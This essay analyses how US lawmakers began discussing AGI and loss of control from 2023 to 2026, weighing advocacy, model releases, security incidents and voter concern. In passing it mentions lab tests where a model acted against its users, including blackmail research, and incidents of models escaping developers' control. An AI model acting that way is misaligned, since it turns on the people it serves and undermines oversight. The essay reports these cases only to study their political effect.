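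President Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" the same week for the opposite purpose. He told the United Nations that he would use it instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He left out the warning that had accompanied the word on web forums. Advocates who count how often politicians say "superintelligence" could therefore easily mistake enthusiasm for concern.

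### Forty members, or twenty

According to a tracker from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, 40 current members of Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Segerie, who cites the tracker, reports that the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months.

The count includes any member who discussed the subject publicly, whether they wanted to stop AGI, win the race to it or ask a witness about it. Segerie places these members at the first two levels of his scale, which range from knowing that serious people see a problem to being convinced of it. He counts only about three champions, members who push for safety even when it hurts them or no one joins them.

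The growth rate can't apply to the whole period. Early 2023 to mid-2026 is about 40 months, enough at that rate for seven doublings, which would turn five members into 640, more than Congress has. Growing from five to 40 takes three doublings, or one every 13 months on average. The faster rate presumably applies to a recent period, perhaps starting around early 2025. A count of everyone who has ever discussed a subject also can't fall when people stop discussing it, so the retreat of 2024 would appear as a pause at most.

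*What Washington Says About AGI* found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. One AI model searched for each member's public statements, and another scored them. The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, so many politicians who never mention extinction may just say little about AI.

The post lists ten Republicans and 11 Democrats, counting Sanders. Seven of them, including six Republicans, appear to care mainly or only about losing a race to China. The other 14 or so have at least some concern about safety, though the author qualifies several of their descriptions with words such as "somewhat" or "maybe". The author found the scores noisy and checked only some of them by hand.

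The two totals differ partly because the estimate of 20 included only members who take AGI seriously, a higher bar than having discussed it. The estimate is also probably about half a year older than the count of 40, judging by the models that readers of the post suggested using instead. If the AI Policy Network's count had been growing at its recent rate, it would have been around 20 then too. Neither total reflects how members voted, and a commenter who works in politics warned that some members speak articulately about an issue but vote against every bill that addresses it.

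Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety have some technical background. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Lieu studied computer science, and Don Beyer has been working on a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. They may have understood the argument sooner, or their credentials may have made it safer for them to repeat. Hollander's theory predicts the second explanation, but these three cases are consistent with both.

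### Stronger models, incidents, voters and advocates

Politicians' language could have changed for reasons unrelated to how advocates framed the danger. Raw Story credits Anthropic's Mythos model with waking "the sleeping giant that is Congress" in spring 2026. The model also seems to have influenced the White House. Trump signed an executive order on AI that Dean Ball called a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

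Segerie concedes that Mythos may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than every civil society group combined. But the officials he met worried only about cyberattacks, and he notes that the executive order didn't cover loss of control. AI's growing power also can't be the whole explanation, because models improved enormously between early 2023 and early 2025, while governments became less interested in safety.

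Security incidents fit the timing of the later bills better. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the kill switch bill to an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) puts in its headline the claim that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". Earlier Common Dreams coverage describes the ban as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that by September lawmakers of both parties were putting forward proposals amid worries that developers were losing control of their models.

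These incidents can't have started the change, because the China hearing took place a year earlier. Laboratory experiments may have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about tests in which a model had acted against the people using it, and Segerie now uses the blackmail research in all his presentations to policymakers.

Voters gave politicians a reason to talk about AI, but not necessarily about extinction. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Sanders said as he presented the ban, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Potential presidential candidates were also publishing AI plans. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an order that September to speed up a California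 law on independent oversight of AI companies. Candidates could have satisfied many angry voters by talking about electricity bills, so voters' anger explains the attention to AI better than it explains a ban on systems that could disempower humanity.

That language resembles what advocates had been saying. Bourgon told the Senate in 2023 that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them. ControlAI was telling British lawmakers the same thing by 2025, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told the China hearing that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown." Moran had just told the witnesses that such systems in effect write their own rules. Advocates clearly helped supply the ideas legislators used, but that doesn't show that advocates made legislators want to use those ideas. Politicians may have asked for briefings because AI was already in the news.

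Advocacy and incidents probably also work together. Segerie draws on Holly Elmore's argument that an alarming event changes people's minds only if they already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, quickly recognize one when it happens, and can see what to do next. A legislator who had heard about loss of control in 2025 would have understood a rogue agent in 2026 differently from one who hadn't. If so, there may be no good answer to how much of the change each cause produced.

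### Which framing gets the credit?

The record shows at least that the subject need not always seem odd. It was a joke in the White House press room in March 2023, and by September 2026 it was the premise of a senator's bill. This fits Hollander's view that what seems odd depends on what a group expects.

The same record doesn't show whether advocates should be blunt. Bourgon named extinction in his statement to the Senate, which fits the case for bluntness. Beall was more cautious. He began with commercial competition against China, then brought up superintelligence as a second race, and told members they should be neither techno-optimists nor "doomers". Observers remember his hearing as a turning point, which fits the case for caution. But the same politicians could have heard both approaches, along with complaints about jobs and data centers, while the models kept improving.

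The politicians also put the warning in their own terms. Krishnamoorthi combined it with concerns about China and chatbots that harm teenagers, and Sanders with concerns about the power of billionaires. Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He is one of the few legislators to have attacked transhumanism, part of the TESCREAL bundle, by name, but he was attacking the technology industry, and he wants stricter rules for AI.

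Comparing the date of each member's first public remark about loss of control with the dates of briefings, model releases and incidents would give better evidence. The AI Policy Network and ControlAI already have some of this information. If members who had heard about extinction spoke up sooner than similar members who had heard only about China or cyberattacks, that would be evidence for bluntness, provided the advocates hadn't chosen to be blunt with the members who seemed most receptive.
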